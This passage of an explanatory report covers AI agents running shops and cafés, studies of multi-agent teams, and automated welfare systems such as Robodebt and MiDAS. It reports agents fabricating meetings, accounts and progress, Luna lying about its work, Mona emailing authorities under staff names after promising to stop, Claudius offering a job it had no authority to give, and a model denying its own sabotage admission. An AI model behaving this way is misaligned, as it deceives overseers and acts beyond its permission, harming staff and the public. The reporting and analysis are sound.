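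The café sold well at first, taking 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) in two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. In May, AP reported that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales since opening but had less than $5,000 left of a starting budget of over $21,000. Much of the money had gone on one-off setup costs.

By November the novelty seems to have worn off. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, the language model fees matched or exceeded the takings. At a guessed 100 kronor per purchase, ten purchases would bring in 1,000 kronor, compared with an average of about 3,100 a day in the first two weeks. Cheaper models would reduce the fees, but the café would still have too few customers. A human manager would probably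 cost more than the model does, so the fees are not the main reason the café is failing.

### Five kinds of failure

Several of the failures were memory lapses. Mona ordered far too much bread on some days and missed the bakeries' deadlines on others, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a tiny café. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told AP that the agent completely forgets an order once the record drops out of its context.

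Luna wrote its own attendance policy, under which three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days were supposed to bring a written warning. Goryachev reports that one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts while Luna lost track of the policy for months. When Andon Labs asked the agent to search its memory for its own rules, it found them, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. The rule had been stored all along, but nothing had prompted Luna to look for it. Relying on lookup has this weakness, as with the note about the landlord who paints over damp. The harness could easily fix the problem for this particular rule by displaying the policy whenever somebody arrives late.

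A second kind of failure was excessive agreeableness. It explains the discounts, the refunds and the leave that closed the shop, and it may also explain the dismissal in August. The Next Web reports that Luna recommended the dismissal and that people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. But LobsterBlog, citing TIME magazine, says that Luna first proposed a formal warning and changed its recommendation only after a manager made clear that they wanted a dismissal. If so, Luna gave in to its owner as it had to its staff. The Next Web also mentions months of earlier warnings and extra training, whereas Goryachev says that there were no earlier warnings.

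More data about shops would probably not make such an agent firmer. Anthropic suspects that the habit comes from training models to be helpful, which developers could change by rewarding them for sound business decisions. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* describes a man who tried and failed to haggle over a $75 hoodie. Claudius might well have given him a discount, which suggests some progress with customers, though one customer is very little evidence.

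The agents also broke laws, or nearly did, without noticing. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It also had no authority to hire anyone. Mona often messages the baristas outside working hours, which AP describes as unacceptable in Swedish workplaces. Luna posted an employee's salary in a Slack channel that colleagues could read. The relevant laws were probably in the models' training data, and Seymour Cash dropped the onion contract as soon as somebody mentioned the Act. The difficulty was recognising that a law might apply. Requiring a legal check before any new type of contract might therefore help, as the price checks did.

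When Mona applied for a licence to sell alcohol, it emailed the authorities under the name of an Andon Labs employee, because officials would supposedly take a human more seriously. After staff objected, it promised to stop, but it soon sent another message under a different colleague's name, according to tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI*. Whether Mona forgot the promise or ignored it, a public agency could not tolerate an official who did this.

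The AI agents fabricated information at every site. For a time, Claudius told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also invented a conversation with "Sarah" at Andon Labs and claimed that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. When employees objected that it was a language model, it tried to email Anthropic's security staff, then noted down a meeting with them that never happened. A year later, Luna offered an employee an advance on her wages through the payment app Venmo, where it had no account. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a public record of AI incidents, reports that Luna also lied about what it had done in the shop.

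False notes such as Vendo's are especially harmful because an agent that depends on notes will later treat them as fact. A housing department has the same problem if an agent records an inspection that nobody carried out. The next agent or official to read the file has no reason to send an inspector.

The last kind of failure was weak commercial judgement. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the baristas pointed out that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned ones for the sandwiches, according to Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. Missing context may explain the eggs, since the agent had never seen the kitchen, but it hardly explains the tomatoes. At Andon Market, Luna spent $700 on prints of its own art, according to The Hustle's *What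 happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*.

Axel Backlund, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Good Morning America that Luna can do each task involved in running a shop, but that some "strategic element" may be missing. Most models lost money at NovaMind too, although they had all the tools they needed.

### What the agents did well

The agents completed many of their individual tasks, which were sometimes quite demanding. Claudius quickly found suppliers of a Dutch brand of chocolate milk and, at a customer's suggestion, started taking advance orders. Blooloop reported that Luna hired painters through the listings site Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them when they finished, and found a contractor to build the furniture and shelves. Local artists negotiated directly with Luna over which of their works the shop would display and on what terms. Backlund told Observer that Luna was good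 at setting prices and handling logistics.

Mona obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, arranged electricity and internet contracts, and opened accounts with wholesalers. When hiring baristas, it turned down applicants with doctorates and engineering experience who had not worked enough with coffee, which seems sensible. According to Lichtenberg's article, Lukas Petersson, the other co-founder, told Fortune that the café had also passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities.

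However, Mona did not always complete tasks well. It could not use BankID, a digital identity that many Swedish services require, so it chose suppliers that did not ask for one. It signed a three-year electricity contract without comparing prices. When it applied for permission for outdoor seating, it sent the police a sketch of a street it had never seen, and they returned the application for correction. The permits and contracts are good evidence that an agent can get through paperwork, but weaker evidence that it gets good terms.

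Petersson concedes that the agents do better in simpler businesses. A vending machine has no staff rota and few regulators, and he told Fortune he doubted humans could run one much better. This is a strong claim from someone with a commercial interest in it, but it is consistent with the improvement at Anthropic.

### What a fair comparison would need

We can't judge how good the agents are from the losses, because no human manager ran a similar boutique nearby with the same rent and the same $100,000. Many new shops lose money in their first months, and a person might have lost as much as Luna or made a profit. The agents' behaviour is better evidence, because hardly any human manager would order eggs for a kitchen without a stove or announce the wrong person as chief executive.

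The accounts also reflect more than the agent's decisions. Spending on painting, furniture and the first stock appears as losses in the early months, even if it was a sensible investment. Publicity improves the results, because some people come to see the AI. Andon Market's website advertises the boutique's appearance on the front page of the New York Times. Luna was trying to make a profit, but the shop's owners cared more about what they could learn. SFist reports that the founders did not expect the shop to be lucrative, and an employee told Axios that the staff were not pushing sales.

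The boutique uses Claude and the café uses Gemini, but the two shops also differ in city, trade, budget and the rules they face, so comparing them cannot show which model manages better. There are more vending machines, but each is a very small business. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven machines, six language models and total sales of more than $14,000, or about $2,000 per machine.

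Vending machines would nevertheless be the best place for a proper experiment. They are cheap and record every sale, and a company could randomly assign each one to an agent or a human manager, then swap the managers after a few months. For large firms, Petersson instead suggests letting an AI run a "shadow copy" of the company alongside the real one. This would show where the AI's choices differ from the managers', but not which were better, because nobody would carry out the AI's decisions.

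Human help complicates every comparison. Claudius could not make a purchase without a person's approval. Andon Labs obtained the boutique's permits, formally employs its staff and guarantees their pay. In Stockholm, people had to register the business and file its tax returns because both required BankID. *On Running a Real Business*, a post under Luna's name, claims that Luna approves orders, art deals and schedule changes without asking anyone, and reports broken tools to its "Board". Luna has lied about its work, so the post is not strong evidence of its independence. Andon Labs could settle the matter by publishing a log of every time its staff stepped in, how long they spent and what would have happened if they hadn't.

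## Teams of AI agents and the division of work

Luna and Mona each managed a shop alone. A housing department has inspectors, caseworkers and lawyers because no one person could do all of its work, and an AI system that ran it would probably also consist of many agents. Developers can run as many copies of a model as they can pay for, and the copies could read a thousand files at once. But agents that divide the work have to tell one another what they have found, whereas a single agent has everything it has read in one context, at least until the context fills up.

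### Teams and single agents on the same budget

A fair comparison between a single agent and a team gives both the same amount of computation, because a team that uses ten times as much may do better for that reason alone. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team in this way, using nine models and six benchmarks. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the system joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, one agent hands out the work and reviews the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate until they agree. A hybrid team has a coordinator and some direct communication between members.

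The table shows how the best and worst kinds of team did on each benchmark, relative to the single agent.

| Type of task | Single agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
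| Fixing bugs in real software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The average change across all of them was −0.3%, so whether a team helps depends almost entirely on the task. In financial analysis, one agent could read the news while another read a company's regulatory filings and a third looked at its operations, and a coordinator combined the findings. In Minecraft, a single agent needed three steps: looking up a recipe, placing the materials and crafting the object. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything useful, and the messages used up computation that the team needed for planning.

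Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by a factor of 4.4. These figures estimate the extra computation that coordination failures cause. The teams' task failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of single agents. Error amplification did not predict performance once the researchers controlled for other factors.

They also found that teams tend to help when a single agent succeeds at less than about 45% of the tasks and to hurt when it does better. If this is right, teams will become less useful for any given task as models improve. But the evidence is thin, because two of the benchmarks used only 20 tasks for each combination of model and team. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, point out that the effect behind the 45% threshold is no longer statistically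 significant after a stricter correction.

Yang and Shi tested the rule on customer service, which is closer to the work of a public office. In about 7,950 simulated conversations, they compared a single agent with a team of three, in which a coordinator talked to the customer, a second agent changed the records and a third advised on company policy. On the same budget, the team did worse than the single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. On average, it scored 28 percentage points lower. Without a budget limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens. The policy adviser was supposed to prevent wrongful changes to customers' records, but it did not measurably reduce them.

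This team had a serious design fault. The coordinator never saw the descriptions of the second agent's tools, and about three quarters of the coordinator's orders to change a record were not carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a corrected version but did not run the full experiment with it. They also used small models, so a well-built team of stronger models might do better.

Larger teams also take more work to coordinate. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the software engineer Fred Brooks argued that adding people to a late project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents that build web applications, with token use per agent lowest at about eight agents and rising beyond that. Eight is not a general optimum, though, because token use doesn't measure the quality of the applications.

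### How a team goes wrong

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,642 records of agent teams at work in seven popular frameworks (ready-made harnesses for teams). The teams failed at between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks, depending on the framework. The researchers sorted the causes into 14 types in three groups: faults in the system's design, misunderstandings between agents and inadequate checking. The failure rates are out of date because the models are from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, but later studies with newer models keep finding similar types of failure.

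Such failures can build on one another. For example, when a family applies for rent support, one agent might read the family's documents, a second might calculate the payment and a third might write the decision.

1. The first agent finds a payslip for €1,900 and an employer's letter that says €1,600. It passes on "income €1,900". The handover has lost the fact that the documents disagree.
2. The second agent calculates the payment and writes "income verified: €1,900" in the shared record. Every later agent will read this as a fact.
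3. The third agent notices that the family seems to get very little. But the calculation is the second agent's job, and the second agent treats income as the first agent's job, so nobody reopens the question.
4. A fourth agent reviews the case. It sees the same figure in three places and approves the decision, although all three come from one reading of one payslip.

The last step removes most of the benefit of having several reviewers. If three reviewers each miss 10% of errors and work independently, all three miss only one error in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all rely on the same faulty summary, or share a blind spot because they are copies of one model, all three can miss close to one in ten. Anthropic had this problem in its shop when it put one Claude in charge of another.

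A team of AI agents may fail to use a correct answer that one of its members has. In a case study of AI forecasting teams, *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a correct minority view that disappeared when the agents criticised one another's forecasts. In another case, later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier ones had found any real evidence. James Zou, a computer scientist at Stanford, found that agents seek a compromise even when they all know which of them is the expert, according to Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams*.

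Cemri and colleagues found that many of the checks in teams of AI agents were superficial. When they added a check that compared the result with the purpose of the task, success improved by 15.6%, but many failures remained.

Other problems arise when agents work for different people. A landlord's agent and the department's agent, for example, each have private information and different aims. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that some failures occur only between such agents, while others, such as losing a shared conversation, cannot occur between them. The same act can also serve one side and fail the other, as when the landlord's agent tells the department that the landlord only painted over the damp.

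### HurumoAI

In the summer of 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI, a small technology company. He told Scientific American that all of its other founders and employees were AI agents. Their task was to build Sloth Surf, an app that wastes time on the internet on the user's behalf.

*Company Run Almost Entirely by AI-Generated Employees Descends Into Chaos* reports that the agents soon described progress on development, user testing and marketing, none of which had happened. Kyle, the agent with the title of chief executive, also invented a Stanford degree and a seven-figure investment. According to R&D World, such inventions were stored permanently in the agents' memory, and the agents later recalled them as true. Ratliff estimated that about 10% of what the agents told him was made up, which leaves a manager to find out which claims are false.

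The agents also failed to end conversations on their own. After Ratliff joked about a company outing, they exchanged more than 150 messages in two hours about venues and dates, until they used up $30 of prepaid credit. He then limited how often each could speak in a meeting, but they often used their turns for compliments. They needed 12 meetings to choose a logo.

This was partly due to Ratliff's design. Science News explains that Kyle was chief executive only in his written instructions. The software gave him no control over the other agents, and nothing made them follow him. A human company with a powerless chief executive and no way to check progress reports might also do badly. HurumoAI had a working prototype of Sloth Surf after three months, but it is unclear how much Ratliff contributed.

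### The AI Village

The AI Village is a longer-running experiment by the research group AI Digest. Agents from several developers have their own computers and share a chat, email and documents, and they work on goals such as raising money for charity. The Village started with four agents running for two hours a day and grew to 27 agents running for eight. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes what she saw there as an outside observer.

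After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file, and when the file gets too long, it writes a shorter version. The shorter version usually keeps the conclusions but often leaves out the doubts and reasons. The agents can search the Village's history and have written many guides for their successors, but they rarely read these guides. Luna had the same trouble with its attendance policy.

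The clearest example of a growing error began with a web tool that the agents built to help poor people find out which benefits they could claim. The agents offered it to the charity Heifer International and received a polite, probably automatic rejection. They treated the reply as a sign of interest and stored it in memory as something to mention to others. By the end of the campaign they were telling people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

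Human correction did not always work either. The agents once invented a document and spent a day looking for it. When people told them it didn't exist, the agents thought they were being deceived, because their logs recorded the search. In a game with secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 admitted in the chat to being one and then denied having said so. Another agent produced the timestamped message, but several agents came to doubt that it was accurate, and the one that had first noticed the admission apologised.

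Kozobarich also describes how quickly a vague goal can grow. In five minutes, a suggestion for a scavenger hunt turned into a plan for time capsules around the world, with environmental sensors, a data dashboard and activities across 24 time zones. Each addition made some sense given the previous one, but no agent was responsible for checking whether the whole plan was still feasible.

Kozobarich picked these incidents because they were striking, and the Village is not a controlled experiment, so we can't tell how common they are. But they weaken the hope that agents from different developers would correct one another because their blind spots differ. The Village's agents come from different developers, and they still often took agreement for proof. She expects better models to fix some of the basic mistakes, but she doesn't expect this to produce better workplaces automatically.

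### A million lines of code in 11 days

The most impressive work by agent teams so far is in software. Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler catches many memory errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), he estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a full year. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work, and he discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and employs him.

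Sumner organised the port into about 50 workflows, procedures that give jobs to many agents. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that he ran 64 copies of Claude at once, in four groups of 16, for the main translation. Agents instructed to look for faults reviewed every change twice before it was made. The agents translated everything in about two days, but none of it compiled, meaning the computer could not turn it into a working program. Claude then spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 compiler errors.

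After that, the agents could use Bun's own tests. These contain about a million checks and are written in a third language, so they work for both the old and new versions. Willison quotes Sumner as saying that for most of the 11 days he read the agents' output himself, looked for problems and had Claude change the procedure that caused them.

Anthropic's Claude Code has used the new version of Bun since June 2026, and Sumner says that barely anyone noticed. Willison found a version of Bun newer than the latest public release in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that Anthropic was using it. Anthropic also says that individual developers there moved ten code packages to new languages within a month. These examples come from the company that makes the product, and it has little reason to publicise failed migrations.

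Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, let its agents work with much less supervision. In January 2026 it had hundreds of agents running on GPT-5.2 spend a week building a web browser without human help. Some planned, some wrote code and some judged the results. Cursor's chief executive said the browser "kind of works", but it was buggy and incomplete (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). A Cursor engineer said he wouldn't give up Chrome for it. The agents did keep working towards the same goal for a week, which the agents in the AI Village often failed to do for an afternoon.

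### Anthropic's measure of its own research

Research is harder to check than a port, because part of the job is deciding what is worth trying. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development is automated. It reported that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

Anthropic says its own models made the ratings. A model may give too much credit to another model's work, especially if it sees only the written record, where the agent's long reports take up more room than a researcher's brief remark that changed the project's direction. Anthropic could test this by having people rate a sample of the projects without seeing the model's ratings. The figure also covers Claude's work in general, so it doesn't measure how well agents work in teams.

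Some parts of research have a clear result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and were close to the maximum score fifteen months later. People usually take longer to decide whether an original result is correct and interesting.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more. This follows from Amdahl's law, by which the steps that don't get faster limit the total speedup. If writing takes 60% of a project's time and review takes 40%, agents that write ten times as fast reduce the total to 46% of the original time (0.40 + 0.06), which makes the project about twice as fast. Even instant writing would make it only 2.5 times as fast.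 A department whose officials must approve every decision would face the same limit.

### Whether an automatic check explains the difference

One explanation for these mixed results is that agent teams succeed when an automatic check can settle whether the work is right, and fail when someone has to judge. Bun fits this explanation very well, since the agents could use the compiler and a million checks to find what was still wrong. The AI Village fits too, because it has no check for whether an agent has done enough to reduce global poverty. Cursor's browser is somewhere in between, because a program can test whether a page displays correctly, but a good browser also needs many decisions about design and priorities.

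The controlled studies fit this pattern much less well. Teams did worse than single agents at fixing bugs, making Minecraft objects and changing an airline's database, even though programs can score all three. The biggest gains were in financial analysis, where the work divides easily into parts. So besides having a check, the agents must be able to do their parts without constantly needing to know what the others are doing, as they could with most of Bun's files.

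The timing of the check may also matter. Bun's agents saw the test results while they worked and could try again, whereas a benchmark's final score comes too late for the agents to use. But timing does not explain everything, because the agents that fixed bugs could also run tests as they worked, and their teams still did slightly worse.

The studies and the software projects conflict partly because they measure different things. Kim and colleagues held computation fixed and measured success, whereas Sumner mostly gained time. Sumner's 64 agents finished the translation in two days. A single agent might have made fewer mistakes, but at the same pace it would have needed about 128 days.

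HurumoAI is a different kind of exception. Whether anyone had carried out user tests was a plain matter of fact, as was whether Heifer International used the benefits tool, but nobody had built a check into the process. A harness could block an "inspection done" entry unless the agent attached a dated photograph and the inspector's name. This would keep many false reports out of the file, though it would not make the agent more honest.

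Some evidence also suggests that teams of agents can manage work without an answer key. Zou's Virtual Biotech has a chief scientist agent, ten types of specialist and a critic that looks for mistakes. Science News reports that it turned messy records of 55,984 clinical trials into an organised dataset of their outcomes. The work is easy to divide because agents can read trials separately, but no test suite can check how they interpret an incomplete record. The result comes from a preprint by the team that built the system, so outside researchers still need to confirm the quality of the data.

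A direct test would give teams and single agents the same tasks, some that divide easily and some that don't. For each kind of task, the agents would have access to the check during the work in only half of the runs. Cemri and colleagues came closest to this test when they added a check to an existing team, but they didn't compare the two kinds of task.

On present evidence, a housing department could reasonably use a team of agents to replace its old rent-support software. The agents could divide up the code, run both versions on last year's cases and investigate every difference. This would only test whether the new software matches the old, so if the old version applied the law incorrectly, the agents would copy the mistake and the tests would still pass. The agents would have no comparable test for a decision about the future of the old tower block, because its results may take years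 to appear.

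## Automated decisions in welfare and tax administration

Software that passes all its tests can still apply the law wrongly. Governments have used such software on whole populations, and courts, auditors and public inquiries have since examined the results in detail. The best-documented cases come from Australia, Michigan, the Netherlands and Indiana. Most of these systems were simple, and the most notorious one relied on basic division, so they are better evidence about institutions than about the limits of modern AI.

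### Robodebt

Australia calculates many social security benefits by the fortnight, and recipients who work must report their earnings for each fortnight. The tax office also records their earnings, but often over a much longer period. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services used the tax records to look for overpayments, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) describes the steps. The system spread the tax office's total evenly over the fortnights and compared each share with what the person had reported. If the figures differed, it sent a letter asking for an explanation. If the person did not send enough payslips or bank statements in time, the system treated the averaged figure as their actual income and calculated a debt.

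Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 on benefits, earning nothing. Under a simplified formula, her benefit is A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Next 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
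| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging assigns to her | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | none claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | – | A$200 |

The last figure is 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200). The system calculates that she was overpaid A$400 in each of 13 fortnights and issues a demand for A$5,200, although she reported her income correctly and owes nothing. Averaging would have been accurate if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, but many people on benefits have irregular work. Students are especially exposed to this error because the academic and tax years don't coincide, as an expert who reported to the public inquiry explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

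By Christmas 2016 the department was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. Some covered income from as far back as 2010, so people had to find payslips from jobs they had left years earlier. In total, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by taking their tax refunds and using private debt collectors.

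Some people may still have owed money even though the debts were unlawful. The class action covered about 648,000 people. The department had worked out the debts of some 202,000 of them largely from their own payslips and bank statements, and the judge thought their claims would probably fail. A mismatch with the tax records was therefore a good reason to ask questions, but the department wrongly treated it as proof. There seems to be no reliable count of how many of the averaged debts were also wrong in amount.

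### Five years of warnings

Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with social security law. The inquiry, a Royal Commission, found that the proposal sent to Cabinet in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later examined the conduct of six people. It found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues in another department who were working on the proposal, and that in 2017 another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It cleared the other four of corruption.

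The Ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that the system complied with the law. By the end of May, an appeals tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 cases. The government kept using averaging and did not appeal to a court that could have settled whether it was lawful. It stopped only in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General had advised that parts of the process were unlawful and a test case had reached the Federal Court.

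Refunds began in July 2020, and a first settlement of A$112 million followed in 2021. The judge who approved it saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and remarked that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then uncovered new evidence. In June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) set the first settlement aside and approved a further A$475 million in compensation. After A$35 million goes to the company that financed the lawsuit, roughly A$3,500 on average remains for each of about 125,000 registered claimants. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives mid-2028 as the expected start of the individually assessed payments, 13 years after the scheme began.

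Estimates of the cost to the government vary with what they include. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) gives A$565 million, which predates the second settlement. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) gives more than A$2.4 billion. This total is close to the sum of all the cancelled debts and both settlements, so it probably includes about A$1 billion that the government never collected and had no right to. The scheme was meant to save money, but the two settlements alone cost about A$660 million, including legal and administrative costs.

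### The same mistake in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency made a very similar mistake before Robodebt started. Its system, MiDAS, decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Government Technology reports that MiDAS ran without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015 and also judged cases dating back to 2007. It flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state reviewed some of these and found that 93% were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The agency has acknowledged that the system falsely accused about 20,000 people, some of whom faced penalties of tens of thousands of dollars.

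The agency also reviewed about 28,000 fraud findings that involved some staff input. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had overturned 6,872 of the first 14,454, or 47.5%. In 72% of these reversals, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a quarter and concluded that the claimant had worked in weeks for which they reported no wages. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

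Human involvement seems to have cut the error rate by about half, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. The remaining error rate was still too high for any court to accept for fraud, because the staff were working with the same averages. Some people whose cases were reversed had probably cheated, since the agency reversed the averaged cases unless an employer supplied a week-by-week record, which employers were often slow to do.

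The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, while MiDAS was still running alone, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). State auditors also found that the agency needed to better explain to people why it was accusing them. By August 2017 the agency had finished its review of fraud determinations and was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). In 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action.

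### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, a risk model contributed to a scandal over childcare allowances, although it was only advisory. The Dutch tax authority pays parents the allowance in advance and checks afterwards whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 the model scored applications, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

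The largest harm came after the model had selected a family for investigation. If officials found a mistake, such as a missing document or a small unpaid contribution, they often demanded the whole year's allowance back, which could come to tens of thousands of euros. The tax authority interpreted the law as ruling out partial repayment, and the highest administrative court agreed until October 2019. A fairer model would have spread investigations more evenly across the population, but the families selected would have received the same ruinous bills.

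The affair came to light slowly, through a lawyer for some of the parents, a 2017 report by the national ombudsman on about 230 families, two persistent members of parliament, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020. The government promised affected parents at least €30,000 each before it resigned in January 2021. The authorities have since recognised more than 30,000 parents as victims, and working out individual losses has taken years.

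### Indiana replaces its caseworkers

Indiana's case was more about removing the staff who dealt with applicants than about an algorithm. In 2006 the state signed a ten-year contract worth about $1.3 billion with an IBM-led group of companies to modernise applications for food assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The Roosevelt Institute, drawing on Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, describes how online forms and a call centre replaced interviews with experienced caseworkers. Applicants had to fax their documents, and staff could not keep up with indexing the millions of pages. The new call-centre employees also had to answer questions they lacked the experience to judge.

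Denials rose by 50%. Eubanks puts the total at about a million over three years, many of them for "failure to cooperate", which could mean that the applicant had missed a phone call or the centre had lost a fax. Some of those denied would have been ineligible under any system. Complaints from applicants, advocates and legislators led the state to cancel the contract in 2009 and bring local caseworkers back into the process. In 2012 Indiana's Supreme Court ruled that the denial notices explained too little for people to know what they had failed to provide. After a decade of litigation, IBM had to pay about $78 million in damages to the state, none of which went to the families.

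### What a more capable model might have caught

A current language model given Australia's Social Security Act and the Robodebt proposal would quite likely notice that the proposal conflicted with the Act's requirement to use fortnightly income. This could be tested because the law and much of the internal correspondence are now public, though a model may have learned about the scandal in training. But the government's lawyers had noticed the conflict before the scheme began, and a model's warning would have gone to the same officials who kept the lawyers' warning out of the Cabinet papers.

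AI is more likely to help where the problem is poor data. A model could have read the payslips people submitted, detected that a bank account received no wages after December, or sent a former employer a request for the employment dates. In Indiana, it could have matched faxed pages to the right application and sent a request for a missing signature instead of letting the case lapse. But someone would still have had to decide that the agency should look for the missing page before denying the claim.

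Normally, someone who claims a debt has to prove it. Robodebt's designers reversed this burden of proof, so the department could assume a debt and the recipient had to disprove it, often with papers she no longer had. This made the scheme cheap to run, and it was a political choice. Indiana's decision to do without experienced caseworkers and the Dutch practice of punishing small mistakes as if they were fraud were also political choices. A more capable model, told to recover as much money as possible under the same rules, might have produced the same false debts and written more convincing letters to collect them.

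Warnings about an automated system sometimes fail to reach anyone who could act on them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a system for identifying tribunal decisions that raise important legal questions and sending them to senior officials. A language model could do much of this work and would be unlikely to miss 29 similar rulings. The Commission also recommended better ways for frontline staff to report problems. These measures would help officials who don't know about a problem, but they wouldn't stop officials who know about it and prefer to keep the savings. The Commission found "dishonesty and collusion" to conceal the scheme's lack of a legal basis (quoted in *Robodebt Royal Commission*, a 2024 summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator).

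Automation was still part of the cause. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the Commission called the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm. Having officials spend half an hour on each of the 20,000 weekly notices would have required about 270 full-time staff, some of whom would surely have complained about what they saw. The Commission wanted agencies to publish their rules and algorithms so outside experts could examine them. Anyone who had read Robodebt's rule could have worked through the A$5,200 debt example in a few minutes. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the legal scholar Carney argues that the reforms since then protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper structural causes of such schemes.

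### How often caseworkers are wrong

Some governments measure the mistakes in their benefit decisions. The US government has states re-examine a random sample of food assistance cases every year. In the 2024 fiscal year, overpayments and underpayments together came to 10.9% of benefits. Some of these errors began with households that misreported their income, and caseworkers also use software, so the figure doesn't measure human error alone. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions counts its officials' mistakes separately. It estimated that these mistakes caused overpayments of about 0.3% of benefit spending in 2023–24, far less than fraud and claimants' mistakes did.

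The two figures measure different things in different programmes, so the thirtyfold gap between them doesn't show that British officials are more careful. Neither is comparable with the much higher 93% in Michigan, which is the share of fraud accusations that were wrong, whereas the other two are shares of all the money paid out. A proper comparison would give caseworkers and the software the same applications and have a panel check the decisions without knowing who or what had made each one.

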